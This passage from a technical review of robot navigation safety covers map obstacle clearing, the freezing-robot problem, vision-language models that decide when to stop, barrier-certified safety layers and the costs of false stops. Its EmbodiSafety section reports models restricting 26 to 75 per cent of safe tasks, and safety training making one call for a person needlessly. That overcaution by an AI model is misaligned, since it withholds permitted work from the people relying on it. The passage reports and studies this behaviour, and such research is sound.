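A map that quickly removes false obstacles can also remove real ones. Huang and colleagues measured both effects along ERA's paths in the same 120 searches and built every map from the same predicted depth. They used sensor depth to decide which blocked cells were false. The last column shows how often a map left the agent with no reachable frontier when a map built from sensor depth still had one.

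| Map | False obstacle cells kept | Real obstacle cells kept | No reachable frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFM, never deletes obstacles | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| ApexNav, as released | 87% | 100% | 83% |
| ApexNav, fastest clearing tested | 46% | 85% | 38% |
| L3MVN, clears what the current view shows as free | 56% | 97% | 59% |
| Map rebuilt every 30 frames | 24% | 45% | 53% |
| ERA | 24% | 89% | 45% |

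ApexNav, another search system, weighs evidence for and against each obstacle, but its released settings require 32 clear frames to remove an obstacle that it has seen many times. Reducing this to two frames removed many more false obstacles, but also about 15 per cent of the cells containing real ones. ERA removed more false obstacles and fewer real ones by being more selective about which cells it treated as observed free space, and by resetting the cells that the agent had crossed.

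ERA's map still lost 11 per cent of the real obstacle cells by the end of a search. Losing a few cells from a long wall may do no harm, because the planner keeps the agent 18 cm away from the cells that remain. But a chair leg may occupy only one or two cells, and if the map loses them, the planner could send the agent straight into the leg. The figure excludes temporary losses, because an obstacle that disappeared from the map and later returned counts as kept.

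Overestimated distances are especially dangerous in a map like this. If a stereo camera mismatches a striped shirt and measures a person as four metres away when they are one metre away, the map marks the space in between as free. Two such frames are enough to erase the person. A glass door can disappear in the same way if the depth model measures the distance to the room behind it.

Resetting cells the robot has already crossed could be worse. If someone steps onto one of these cells, ERA clears it again after every update, whatever the camera shows. The map would register the person only after the robot had tried to drive there and failed to move. This is a clever use of evidence in an empty simulated building, but in a storeroom the robot would have to bump into the person first. The rule is suitable for route planning only if a separate safety layer reads the sensor directly and can stop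 the robot regardless of the map.

Speed is another reason to keep the two apart. On a real robot, ERA took about 0.7 seconds for each step of perception and planning. If the storeroom robot's safety stop took that long to react instead of 0.2 seconds, it would have to trigger 1.3 metres farther away.

The simulated tests were also easier than a working storeroom in some respects. The scenes were static, so nobody walked through a gap that had just been marked as clear on the map. The scores measured success and path length but not collisions. The agent also received its exact position from the simulator. When Huang and colleagues added position errors that averaged 0.96 metres by the end of a search, ERA still succeeded in 66.9 per cent of searches, so perfect positioning does not explain the main result.

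In a small trial on a real robot, a wheeled humanoid looked for chairs, bins and plants in university corridors, using one colour camera and measuring its position from its wheels. It stopped within a metre of the target in 11 of 12 runs, which is consistent with a true success rate from about 62 to nearly 100 per cent. In the other run, it never met its conditions for stopping.

A separate set of runs from matched starting positions gives clearer evidence that the changes to the map were responsible. A version that never cleared obstacles from its map and explored only frontiers failed all six runs. It succeeded in one run when clearing was added, and in all six when new viewpoints were added as well.

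### The freezing robot problem

Robots can also run out of routes when every obstacle on the map is real. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) described a "freezing robot" problem in crowds. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot halts or makes needless detours.

One cause is uncertainty about where people will go. Suppose a planner's estimate of each person's velocity can be off by up to 0.3 m/s in any direction. After four seconds, each person could be anywhere within 1.2 metres of their predicted position. If two people are predicted to be two metres apart, the whole gap between them appears blocked, although they may never move into it.

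*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) showed that better prediction does not solve the problem. If several people walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, even a perfect forecast of their current paths leaves no gap. But people make room for each other, and would often do the same for the robot. A planner that does not account for this may take an extreme detour, and in one cafeteria run the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

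Trautman's answer was a planner that predicts how people and the robot will adjust to each other. He tested it and other methods in 488 runs in a busy university cafeteria. At nearly one person per square metre, the best version did about as well as a human steering the robot remotely. A planner that did not account for cooperation was unsafe more than three times as often, and one that only reacted to nearby obstacles failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

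The drawback is that the robot now depends on people moving out of its way. This may fail if a person is looking at a phone, and it will fail if the obstacle is a carton. *Frozone* (2020) avoids this dependence by predicting where pedestrians are likely to trap the robot and steering around those areas. It is designed for moderately dense crowds of up to one person per square metre.

Similar problems occur even when very few people are present. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (Sun, Trautman and Murphey, 2024) considers one person and one robot approaching a doorway wide enough for both. If the robot assumes that the person will not move over, it gives way unnecessarily. Sun, Trautman and Murphey argue that the robot has to predict how the person's willingness to share space changes near the door, but their evidence is a single worked case.

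Planners trained in simulation freeze less often but are somewhat less safe. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal, 2026) tested one such planner in an area three metres square with up to 21 simulated pedestrians. The planner reached its goal in more than 99 per cent of runs and froze much less than planners based on geometric rules, but it had at least one collision in 14 per cent of runs with randomly moving crowds. A robot with that record would still need a separate safety layer, which would probably stop it most of the time in such a dense crowd.

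By contrast, the robot in *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) had no collisions in 300 trials, but the share of trials in which it ran out of time rose from 7 to 59 per cent as the crowd grew denser. Safe paths still existed, but the planner gave better scores to those with very little forward movement, so the robot waited for people to move out of the way.

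*CoCoNav* deals with a similar conflict in its uncertainty margins. If the planner has to satisfy every margin while it searches for a path, it may find none. The software therefore lets the planner relax the margins during the search, then checks the resulting path and an emergency manoeuvre against the full margins before the robot moves.

A robot stalled by a false obstacle in a still room has to find a safe way to change its view, even if that means moving away from its goal. Waiting does little to help there, although it can work in a crowd because people eventually move.

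## Stops decided by vision-language models, and the geometric checks placed beneath them

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. A robot can send it a camera image with an instruction such as "go to the shelf" and act on the reply. Designers have two main ways to make such a robot stop safely. They can let the model decide from the images when to halt, or they can let it propose movements and have a separate safety layer check the measured clearance before the robot carries them out.

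Letting a vision-language model decide when to stop adds a source of error, because the model can misjudge a scene even when every measured distance is correct. But it can also recognise dangers that no distance measurement would reveal.

### Judging danger from images

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well 16 models respond to risks in a robot's surroundings. The test has 1,092 tasks with a single image and 540 with a sequence of two to eight frames. In each task, the model reads the robot's instruction and chooses to carry on, carry on with precautions, ask a question or refuse. In the sequences, it can also correct a failure itself or call for a person. An answer counts as fully correct only if the model chooses the right response, identifies the risk and proposes a workable next action.

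Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 56.1 per cent of answers fully correct on single images and 61.5 per cent on sequences. Two error rates in the table are relevant to stopping. "Restricted" is the share of safe tasks in which the model did anything other than carry on, and "Ignored" is the share of tasks in which it carried on as normal when it should have refused, asked, taken precautions or called a person.

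| Model | Images: restricted | Images: ignored | Sequences: restricted | Sequences: ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.2% | 4.6% | 42.1% | 3.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.7% | 6.5% | 26.3% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.4% | 1.2% | 52.6% | 10.2% |
| MiMo-Embodied-7B | 1.5% | 66.1% | 35.1% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.9% | 64.7% | 47.4% | 23.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B after safety training | 17.4% | 7.0% | 71.9% | 0.0% |

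The six commercial models ignored 1 to 10 per cent of dangers but restricted 26 to 75 per cent of safe tasks. On single images, several small open models ignored many dangers but restricted few safe tasks. Safety training made Qwen3.5-4B ignore far fewer dangers on single images, while restricting only moderately more safe tasks. On sequences, the same training made it restrict most safe tasks. It also called for a person in 55.6 per cent of the cases the robot could have resolved by itself, up from 7.1 per cent.

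A restriction may be only a question or a slower speed, so these figures are not rates of false and missed stops. The sequences include just 57 safe tasks, so the difference between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra is only nine tasks.

Cui and colleagues used a video generator to make the images, because staging real accidents would be dangerous. A generated scene has no true distances to check an answer against. The test can therefore show whether a model recognises a blade pointing at someone, but not whether it can tell 1.9 metres from 2.5. Some of the answers did not depend on the images. GPT-5.6 Sol got 50.3 per cent of the single-image tasks fully correct with the images, and 32.3 per cent with only the instructions.

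Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, tested judgements of nearness more directly. They labelled 34,912 frames from 25 recordings of real robots, mainly by the distance to the nearest person or obstacle. The threshold for an unsafe frame was 0.35 to 0.6 metres, depending on the robot, and the threshold for a potentially unsafe one was 0.8 to 1.2 metres. Three open models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, classified every frame using the most recent 2 to 32 images.

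The best accuracy was 73.4 per cent, but always answering "safe" would have scored 71.6 per cent, the share of frames that were safe. No model recognised more than 1.06 per cent of the unsafe frames, or about 15 of 1,419. The models missed almost every unsafe frame even in the half of the set-ups where they also received motion and lidar data, including the distance to obstacles. A conventional safety layer would have compared that distance with a limit. The instructions described the three categories without giving numerical limits, which may have made the task harder.

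The models were better at warning in advance. Farooq and colleagues counted "potentially unsafe" as a warning and checked whether it came before each of 86 unsafe events. InternVL, one of the three models, warned before 84 of them in each of two set-ups. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that warned constantly would catch all 86, and InternVL classified only 54 and 57 per cent of frames correctly in those set-ups.

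The set-up with the highest number of useful warnings gave 19, each of which left enough time to stop and no more than five seconds to spare. Another 49 warnings came earlier, 11 came too late, and the model missed the other seven events. A robot that halted at every warning would therefore often stop long before it needed to. The much larger models in *EmbodiSafety* might do better, but Farooq and colleagues did not test them.

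### A learned collision probability

Berger, Winter and Flohr (2026), in *Dear LLaVA, Please Drive*, adapted and trained LLaVA-1.6, an open vision-language model, to steer a robot and decide when to halt it. The adapted model takes a depth map and a goal position as input. It produces five points along a path and a probability that following the path would cause a collision. If the probability exceeds 0.5, the robot halts.

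The model learned to do this in simulation, where the distance from every point to the nearest obstacle was known. Training penalised paths that passed too close to obstacles, strayed from the goal or were not smooth. The model also learned to predict which paths would end in a collision.

A threshold of 0.5 treats a false stop as being just as bad as a missed one. If F is the cost of a false stop, M is the cost of a missed stop and the predicted probabilities are accurate, the robot should halt whenever the probability exceeds:

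F / (F + M)

If a missed stop is 99 times as bad as a false one, the threshold should be 0.01. The designer would then have to establish that the model can distinguish a 1 per cent risk from a 0.1 per cent risk, which would take far more than a few dozen test runs.

Berger and colleagues tested a real wheeled robot, which avoided contact in 25 of 35 runs: 12 of 20 deliveries in a cluttered office and 13 of 15 outdoor runs, most of which involved finding an injured person. They describe the contacts as minor, with a wheel touching something in a narrow passage. They blame the path-following software because it did not fully account for the robot's size and how it turns. The robot was about 0.87 metres wide, so a path that was clear for its centre could still be too narrow for its wheels.

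In an outdoor run, a high collision probability stopped the robot in front of the injured person it had been sent to find. This completed the task, so the same output served as both a safety stop and a task stop. Raising the stopping threshold to reduce false stops might also let the robot drive closer to the people it was meant to help.

Berger and colleagues trained one version of the model on depth maps and another on colour images from the same 12 simulated environments. In simulated tests, the colour version often mistook shadows for obstacles and predicted collisions where the ground was clear. The depth version did not make this mistake because shadows do not appear as obstacles in a correct depth map. In one forest test, the colour version never reached a goal, while the depth version scored 0.94 out of 1 on a measure that combines reaching the goal with taking a short route.

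The system takes about one second from capturing an image to sending a movement command. If the storeroom robot took one second to react instead of 0.2, the separation formula's required distance from an approaching person would rise from 1.57 to 3.65 metres, before allowances. The person would cover 2.40 metres while the robot reacted and braked, and the robot would cover 1.25. For a fixed obstacle, the required distance would rise from 0.45 to 1.25 metres.

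Driving slowly would not solve this problem, because a person walks 1.6 metres during the delay alone. Obstacles covered about 45 per cent of the office floor in the delivery runs. With a 3.65-metre trigger distance for every object, a robot there could hardly ever move.

### The body behind the camera

In *Embodied Agents Take Control*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let 14 general-purpose models move forward, turn left, turn right or stop. Each model received a single colour image whenever it requested one, but had no depth map, no record of its position and no signal when it hit something.

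The models navigated well in simulation. In a test of following written directions through buildings, the best model, Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded in 83 per cent of runs, compared with 94 per cent for a human tester using the same controls. In a related test, GPT-6 Astra scored 89 per cent and the tester scored 83 per cent.

The first test counted a task stop within three metres of the goal as a success, so its results are weak evidence about safety stops. A simulated robot can also push against furniture without hurting anyone. Zhou and colleagues examined 18 failed runs by Claude Opus 5.5 and found that in ten of them something had blocked the robot and the model had received no signal of it. In one run, the robot stayed in the same doorway for more than 100 steps while the software reported every forward movement as completed.

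The models are also too slow to act as a safety stop. Claude Opus 5.5 typically took 66 seconds and 25 model calls to complete a run. That is roughly 2.6 seconds per call, long enough for a person to walk more than four metres.

Zhou and colleagues let Claude Fable 5 control a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, in 31 trials. In two of these, the robot started from the same place with the same instruction to go through a door, turn left and walk to a cardboard figure. In one, it cleared the doorway before turning and reached the figure. In the other, it turned while part of its body was still in the doorway, and its rear caught on the edge of the wall. The model then misjudged the robot's position, and the robot never reached the figure.

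A depth map gives distances from the camera, but a safety stop needs the distance from the nearest part of the robot, which may still be in a doorway after the camera has passed through. Suppose a robot is 0.8 metres long and 0.6 metres wide, with a camera at the middle of its front edge. A shelf 0.75 metres directly to the side of the camera is only 0.45 metres from the robot's side. A controller that uses the camera distance overestimates the clearance by 0.3 metres, even if the camera is perfectly accurate.

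The difference matters more when the robot turns. Halfway through a doorway 0.9 metres wide, the same robot has 15 cm to spare on each side, and its camera is already 40 cm beyond the frame and may see only open floor. If the robot turns on the spot, its sides hit the frame after about 48 degrees.

Software can prevent this by storing the door frame's position and comparing it with the robot's whole outline, but it needs an accurate record of how the robot has moved. In another trial, the model ordered a turn of about 90 degrees, but the Go2 turned only about 11. The software reported the requested turn as if the robot had completed it, and the robot continued in the wrong direction until someone stopped it. With an error of that size, a robot that walked two metres would end up about 2.5 metres from its intended position.

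The model could sometimes identify what had gone wrong. When the robot caught on a kitchen doorway in another trial, the model identified the unseen rear of the body as the cause and freed the robot with small turns. Zhou and colleagues designed the 31 trials by hand to test particular abilities, so the results show that these failures occur but not how often they would in normal use.

### When the camera image freezes

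A model that decides from images also needs those images to be current. Suh, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blackout vs. Freeze*, studied two models, π0.5 and GR00T, that convert images and instructions directly into robot-arm movements. The arm had one camera overlooking the scene and another on its wrist. The researchers replaced the image from one camera with either a black image or a frozen copy of the last frame before the fault.

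The table shows the outcomes of simulated runs in which the wrist camera failed at the start. Each figure is a share of 150 runs by a model that also received the arm's current position.

| Outcome | π0.5, black | π0.5, frozen | GR00T, black | GR00T, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 21.3% | 0.0% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Contact force above 100 newtons for at least a quarter of a second | 0.0% | 36.0% | 3.3% | 28.0% |
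| A joint exceeded its speed limit | 0.0% | 38.0% | 3.3% | 82.0% |

A frozen image was much more dangerous than a black one in these runs, probably because it still looked like a normal view. For the first second after the wrist image froze, the commanded movements went in almost the same direction as they did without a fault. The image became increasingly out of date as the arm moved, and between about 2.5 and 4 seconds after the freeze, the commands had almost no relation to the normal ones.

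Black images caused more problems when the arm was already holding something. If the wrist image went black after the gripper had closed, GR00T dropped the object in 6.7 per cent of runs, compared with 4.0 per cent when the image froze. Without information about the arm's position, the drop rate with a black image rose to 42.7 per cent.

Suh and colleagues also ran π0.5 on a real arm, with ten trials for each fault. It completed nine trials when the scene camera's image was black and five when it was frozen, but none when the wrist camera had either fault. In two of the nine successful trials, the arm touched something it was not supposed to, which would not show up in a test that recorded only task success.

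Training for camera faults can help a model keep working when a camera fails, but it does not always make the model safer. When Suh and colleagues added black images to π0.5's training data, its success rate with a frozen scene camera rose from 2.7 to 53.0 per cent. But a version trained for wrist-camera faults without information about the arm's position made unintended contact in 10.0 per cent of time steps when the wrist image froze, up from 5.9 per cent.

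A conventional safety stop is vulnerable to frozen images too. If a depth map freezes when the nearest shelf is three metres away, the reading stays at three metres while the robot drives into the shelf. A persistence filter does not help, because every frame contains the same error. The safety layer therefore has to check that each frame is new, for example with a frame counter, and halt the robot if new frames stop arriving.

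### Checking clearance before the robot moves

Kulkarni, Katragadda and colleagues (2026), in *Caging Vision-Language Navigation for Legged Robots via Barrier-Certified Safety Architecture*, let the model choose where to go but not how close the robot may come to an obstacle. Their system works as follows:

1. The model chooses a turn of up to 45 degrees or a forward movement of up to 75 cm.
2. Software converts this into a goal on a map built from the robot's sensors. If the goal is within 0.3 metres of an obstacle, the software looks for a better one nearby.
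3. A planner generates 200 possible movements for the next 2.5 seconds and refines them over ten rounds.
4. The safety layer rejects any movement that would approach an obstacle too quickly.
5. The robot carries out the first command of the best remaining movement, and the planner starts again. If no movement remains, the robot stops.

The map stores a distance field, which gives the distance from any point on the floor to the nearest obstacle. The distance is positive in free space, zero at an obstacle's surface and negative inside it. The software represents the robot's body as several circles and calculates the clearance h of each circle by subtracting its radius from the distance at its centre. Separate circles cover the rear, so the safety layer can reject a turn that would swing the rear into a door frame.

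For every circle, each step of 0.05 seconds has to satisfy a barrier condition:

h at the next step ≥ 0.95 × h now

The robot can therefore lose at most 5 per cent of its clearance in each step. This is the same limit as a control barrier function with γ set to 1 per second, so the robot may approach at up to 1 m/s when its clearance is one metre.

The condition implies that the robot never hits anything. If the robot starts with clearance h₀, its clearance after k steps is at least 0.95ᵏ × h₀. This lower bound is 36 per cent of the starting clearance after one second and about 5 per cent after three, and it never reaches zero. The robot also always has a safe command available, because standing still leaves its clearance from a fixed obstacle unchanged.

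Kulkarni and colleagues tested the system with four models on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot in a space 12 metres square. Each model attempted 15 instructions, once with the cage and once without. A run counted as a collision if the robot touched an obstacle or crossed a set boundary around the obstacle. All 60 runs without the cage involved a collision and none of the 60 runs with it did, although 60 runs are too few to rule out an occasional collision.

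That comparison exaggerates the effect of the barrier condition, because turning off the cage also turned off the movement planner and a separate route planner, leaving the robot with no software to steer it around obstacles. Other tests removed only the barrier condition and kept the movement planner on.

| Test | Collisions without barrier condition | Collisions with it |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, fixed obstacle, no route planner | 16 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
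| Humanoid, obstacle introduced suddenly, with route planner | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Quadruped, simple instructions | 67% | 20% |
| Quadruped, complex instructions | 91% | 8% |

The humanoid results are good evidence that the barrier condition itself prevents collisions, but it does not make the model better at the task. In the test with a fixed obstacle, Claude completed two of five tasks without a collision when the barrier condition was off. When it was on, the robot no longer hit anything, but Claude completed none of the tasks.

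### What the proof takes for granted

Kulkarni and colleagues attribute most of the quadruped's remaining collisions to thin wires, table edges, narrow poles and objects in the blind spots of an older lidar. The map missed these obstacles, and the safety layer calculates clearance from the map, so it could not stop the robot for them.

The barrier condition does not detect range errors either. Suppose a striped shirt again makes a person one metre away appear four metres away. When the robot drives forward and touches them, the map still shows three metres of clearance, and the barrier condition would allow a speed of 3 m/s. The robot has satisfied the condition at every step, and the proof is still correct for the obstacles on the map.

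Underestimating the range to an obstacle causes a milder form of false stop. If the map places the storeroom shelf at 1.7 metres instead of 4.0, the robot slows as it approaches the false position and never gets within 2.3 metres of the real shelf. If the planner cannot find a way around, the robot stalls.

Subtracting a margin from h would restore the guarantee for small errors, but no practical margin would cover a glass door missing from the map.

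The proof also assumes that the robot moves exactly as commanded. This assumption fails if the robot turns 11 degrees instead of the planned 90, or if it reacts late.

Moving people are a more basic problem, because a stopped robot still loses clearance when someone walks towards it. With one metre of clearance, the barrier condition allows the storeroom robot to approach at 1.0 m/s. That is enough room to stop for a shelf, but an approaching person requires at least 1.57 metres. A robot that works among people would still need a trigger distance from the separation formula. Kulkarni and colleagues plan to add moving obstacles and map uncertainty to their analysis.

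### Hazards that distance cannot reveal

Despite these gaps, Kulkarni and colleagues make a strong case that safety should depend on measured clearance rather than on whether the AI model is right. A designer can then replace the model without having to show that the new one is safe. In their tests, the caged humanoid had no collisions with any of the four models, although some models completed far more tasks than others.

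In *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that safety systems need more than distance measurements. They call traditional sensors "semantically blind" because these cannot tell a trained operator from an intruder, or normal work from a dangerous action. This can cause unnecessary stops and leave risks hidden. They propose that a safety system should also recognise unexpected objects and dangerous behaviour, such as a person falling.

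Everyday tasks support their argument. A robot can pass every clearance check while putting a glass of water beside electrical equipment. A robot handing someone a knife has to come close to them whichever way the blade points, so distance cannot separate a safe handover from a dangerous one.

Even so, Huang and colleagues do not let a language model decide when to stop. In their prototype, it helps engineers turn a safety standard into a formula before the robot starts work. When the robot is running, a neural network detects people and a fixed rule stops the robot if anyone is too close. The rule requires a distance of:

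v × T + m

Here v is the greatest speed at which the person and robot can approach each other, T is the delay before the stop command, and m is the braking margin. Huang and colleagues suggest setting m to 1.5 times the robot's braking distance. For the storeroom robot, this gives 2.6 × 0.2 + 1.5 × 0.25, or about 0.90 metres. The separation formula requires 1.57 metres because it also includes the 0.80 metres that the person walks while the robot brakes. Engineers therefore need to check any rule that a language model helps to write, as Huang and colleagues recognise.

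A designer can combine a vision-language model with a geometric safety layer by letting the model add stops but never cancel them. The model might halt the robot for a spill, while the safety layer still halts it for anything inside the trigger distance. If the safety layer has its own sensor and its own connection to the brakes, an error by the model cannot cause the safety layer to miss a stop.

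The model could still halt the robot unnecessarily. GPT-6 Astra was the least restrictive of the commercial models Cui and colleagues tested, yet it restricted 26 per cent of safe tasks in sequences and 42 per cent in single images. False spoken warnings can also make such agents halt, and telling them to ignore doubtful warnings may make them less responsive to real ones.

Letting the model cancel stops as well would remove many of the false stops that furniture causes. But if the model mistook a person for an object, the robot would miss a stop, which is also the danger of using a thermal camera to tell people from carts.

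## What an unnecessary stop costs

Letting a vision-language model add stops but never cancel them is safe only if an extra stop does no harm. The storeroom robot nearly meets this condition because it has wheels, stays upright without power and carries cartons. Stopping for a phantom obstacle does little more than delay it. Other machines can hurt someone by stopping. Even harmless stops can lead to danger if they happen so often that people switch the safeguard off.

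The time a robot loses to false stops depends mainly on how it restarts. A robot that makes 20 false stops an hour and restarts by itself after five seconds loses 100 seconds an hour, or less than 3 per cent of its working time. If each one is an emergency stop that takes a worker three minutes to clear, the 20 stops take up the whole hour. Even if each robot made only one such stop an hour, a worker who looks after ten robots would spend half the day restarting them.

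### Robots that can fall over

A humanoid robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. Cutting the power makes a wheeled cart safer, but it can make a humanoid fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. "It can fall over and crush you," the safety engineer Michele Silva said in a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. Manufacturers said they knew of no serious injuries caused by humanoids, but the machines are getting heavier.

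Agility Robotics' Digit 5, a warehouse humanoid, weighs 129 kg and stands 1.81 metres tall, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. If it fell over like a rigid pole, it would release about 1,150 joules, roughly 18 times its kinetic energy when moving at 1 m/s, and its head would hit the floor at about 7 m/s. It could strike anyone within 1.8 metres.

The separation formula does not account for this. It ensures that the robot stops before a person reaches it, but the person may be well under a metre away by then. Adding Digit's height to the storeroom trigger distance would nearly double that distance, from 1.90 to about 3.7 metres, and the robot would then stop for much more of the furniture.

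Agility's engineers instead keep the power on while the robot stops. An earlier Digit's emergency button started this kind of stop, called a category 1 stop, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. A two-legged robot may still topple if it is standing when the power then goes off, so it first needs to reach a posture it can hold without power.

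When someone comes too close to Digit 5, a separate safety controller makes the robot walk around them, stop or sit down. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You*, describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner. Agility's chief technology officer said the response depends on the kind of human presence the robot detects.

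Crouching makes a fall less harmful. Reducing the robot's height by a third reduces the reach and energy of a fall by about a third. But the robot needs working motors and balance software all the way down, so crouching is a good response to a person nearby but not to a dead battery or a failed joint.

If a joint such as a knee stops responding on the 4NE1, an 80 kg humanoid made by the German company Neura Robotics, the robot tries to recover its balance. If it can't, it collapses onto itself, which the company's founder, David Reger, compared to a building imploding, according to Mint. Folding up should keep the robot from falling at full length. Reger gave no figures for how far its limbs spread or how hard they land, and someone standing beside it could still be hurt.

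A false stop can itself cause one of these robots to fall. Suppose one crouch in 100,000 ends in a fall, and a warehouse runs 100 humanoids for 20 hours a day. If sensor errors caused one false stop per robot per hour, the fleet would have a fall about every 50 days. With 20 per hour, it would have one every two and a half days, though not necessarily with anyone nearby.

Other companies avoid the problem by building robots without legs. Dexmate puts the battery and electronics in a wheeled base, and its co-founder told the Wall Street Journal that the robot will not fall.

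### A standard for robots that must balance

Engineers designing safety stops for humanoid robots still have no dedicated international standard to follow. A proposal on the website of BSI, the British standards body, describes the gaps in three existing standards. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks but excludes robots that have to balance. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of their moving around, and ISO 13482 covers service robots but not their use on industrial sites.

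ISO is drafting a standard to fill the gap, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It applies to any robot, whatever its shape, that needs active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. This includes four-legged robots and wheeled ones that balance like a Segway, but would exclude a humanoid torso on a stable wheeled base.

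ISO approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. The target publication date is May 2028. The text is now a committee draft under review, so its requirements can still change. Agility proposed the standard, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*, and expects to start general sales of Digit 5 by the end of 2027, several months before the standard is due.

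The draft covers only industrial workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It leaves out household robots and the hazards of loads such as acids and molten metal. A second part will cover how companies integrate these robots into a workplace.

### Stopping with a full cup

Stopping can spill what a robot is carrying, even if the robot itself cannot fall over. Suppose the storeroom robot has a cup of hot coffee, 8 cm wide, on its tray. While the robot slows at a steady rate a, the coffee's surface settles at a tilt whose tangent is a/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 2 m/s², the tilt is 11.5 degrees. If the braking begins suddenly, the surface first swings to about twice that angle, and the coffee climbs 1.7 cm up the side of the cup.

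Braking more gently solves this but lengthens the stop. To keep the tilt within 5 degrees, the robot can decelerate at no more than about 0.86 m/s², even if the braking builds up smoothly, so it takes at least 1.17 seconds to stop instead of 0.5. The required distance from an approaching person rises from 1.57 to about 2.97 metres before allowances, so the robot would also make more false stops.

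A robot arm can do better because it can tilt the cup as it slows, as a waiter does with a tray. *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots* (Hynninen and Kyrki, 2026) describes software that plans such a stop. The software treats the liquid as a pendulum whose length is determined by the container's width and the liquid's depth. For water 10 cm deep in a cylinder 8 cm wide, the pendulum is about 2.2 cm long and swings about 3.4 times a second.

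Twenty times a second, the software plans the container's movement for the next two seconds. It looks for the plan that reduces speed fastest while respecting the arm's limits and keeping the liquid's tilt, measured relative to the container, below a set angle. It carries out the first step and then plans again. Exceeding the tilt limit adds a large penalty to a plan's score rather than ruling the plan out, because an absolute limit might leave the software with no plan at all.

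Hynninen and Kyrki tested the software on a real arm carrying water, with a limit of 5 degrees. They stopped the arm at two points in a looping movement, when it was travelling at roughly 0.4 to 0.5 m/s. For comparison, they also tested it without the model of the liquid.

| Stopping point and water depth | Without liquid model | With liquid model |
|---|---|---|
| Point 1, 30 mm | 0.66 s, 25.1° | 1.02 s, 5.9° |
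| Point 1, 60 mm | 0.72 s, 26.4° | 0.99 s, 5.0° |
| Point 1, 100 mm | 0.72 s, 21.3° | 0.98 s, 5.3° |
| Point 2, 30 mm | 0.69 s, 9.6° | 0.69 s, 6.2° |
| Point 2, 60 mm | 0.70 s, 8.9° | 0.68 s, 5.7° |
| Point 2, 100 mm | 0.69 s, 8.3° | 0.70 s, 5.0° |

A tilt of 26.4 degrees raises the water by 2 cm at the side of this container, compared with 3.5 mm at 5 degrees. The gentler stop took no longer at point 2, probably because the arm was moving mostly downwards and vertical braking barely tilts the surface. It took 0.26 to 0.36 seconds longer at point 1. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.42 to 0.58 metres in that time, so the designer would have to increase the trigger distance by at least that much.

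The results also depend on a reasonable model of the liquid. When Hynninen and Kyrki deliberately made the pendulum 50 per cent too long, the arm braked too hard and the tilt reached 7.7 degrees. They note that an irregularly shaped mug may be hard to model or may not fit the method at all.

Two of the method's assumptions could fail in a cluttered room. It treats all directions as equally hazardous and assumes that the arm is free to move in any of them, so an arm that swings sideways to keep coffee from spilling could move towards the person who triggered the stop. The software also assumes, without measuring, that the liquid's surface is level with the container when the stop begins. This is true if the arm was moving smoothly, but a robot that keeps detecting things that aren't there may stop, restart and stop again while the liquid is still sloshing.

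An unnecessary stop can also make a robot drop what it is carrying. This happens if a category 0 stop cuts the power to a gripper that needs power to hold on. In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) argue that a robot must steady its load or put it down before abandoning a task. Their argument applies directly to emergency stops, though they support it with thought experiments, not trials.

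### Phantom braking on the road

The best field record of unnecessary stops comes from road vehicles, because drivers report them to a regulator. On 29 June 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed an inquiry into sudden braking in about 695,000 Tesla cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), which opened the inquiry, listed 354 complaints and no crashes. The closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), lists about 25,900 reports from drivers and from Tesla, and no crashes or injuries.

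The inquiry covered cruise control and driver assistance, including Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. Automatic emergency braking is a separate system in these cars and sounds a warning when it acts. Typically, a car at motorway speed slowed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, although the driver could see nothing ahead in the lane. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Some of Tesla's data also matched its switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone.

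A simple calculation helps explain why nobody crashed. If the driver behind brakes just as hard but reacts later, the gap between the vehicles shrinks by:

speed lost × reaction time

When a car slows by 20 mph, or 8.9 m/s, a driver behind it who reacts in 1.5 seconds loses about 13 metres of gap. At 30 m/s, a driver who keeps a two-second distance has 60 metres. A tailgater could still have hit one of the Teslas, but they did not stop completely. Their drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking, whereas a robot working alone has no driver to do so.

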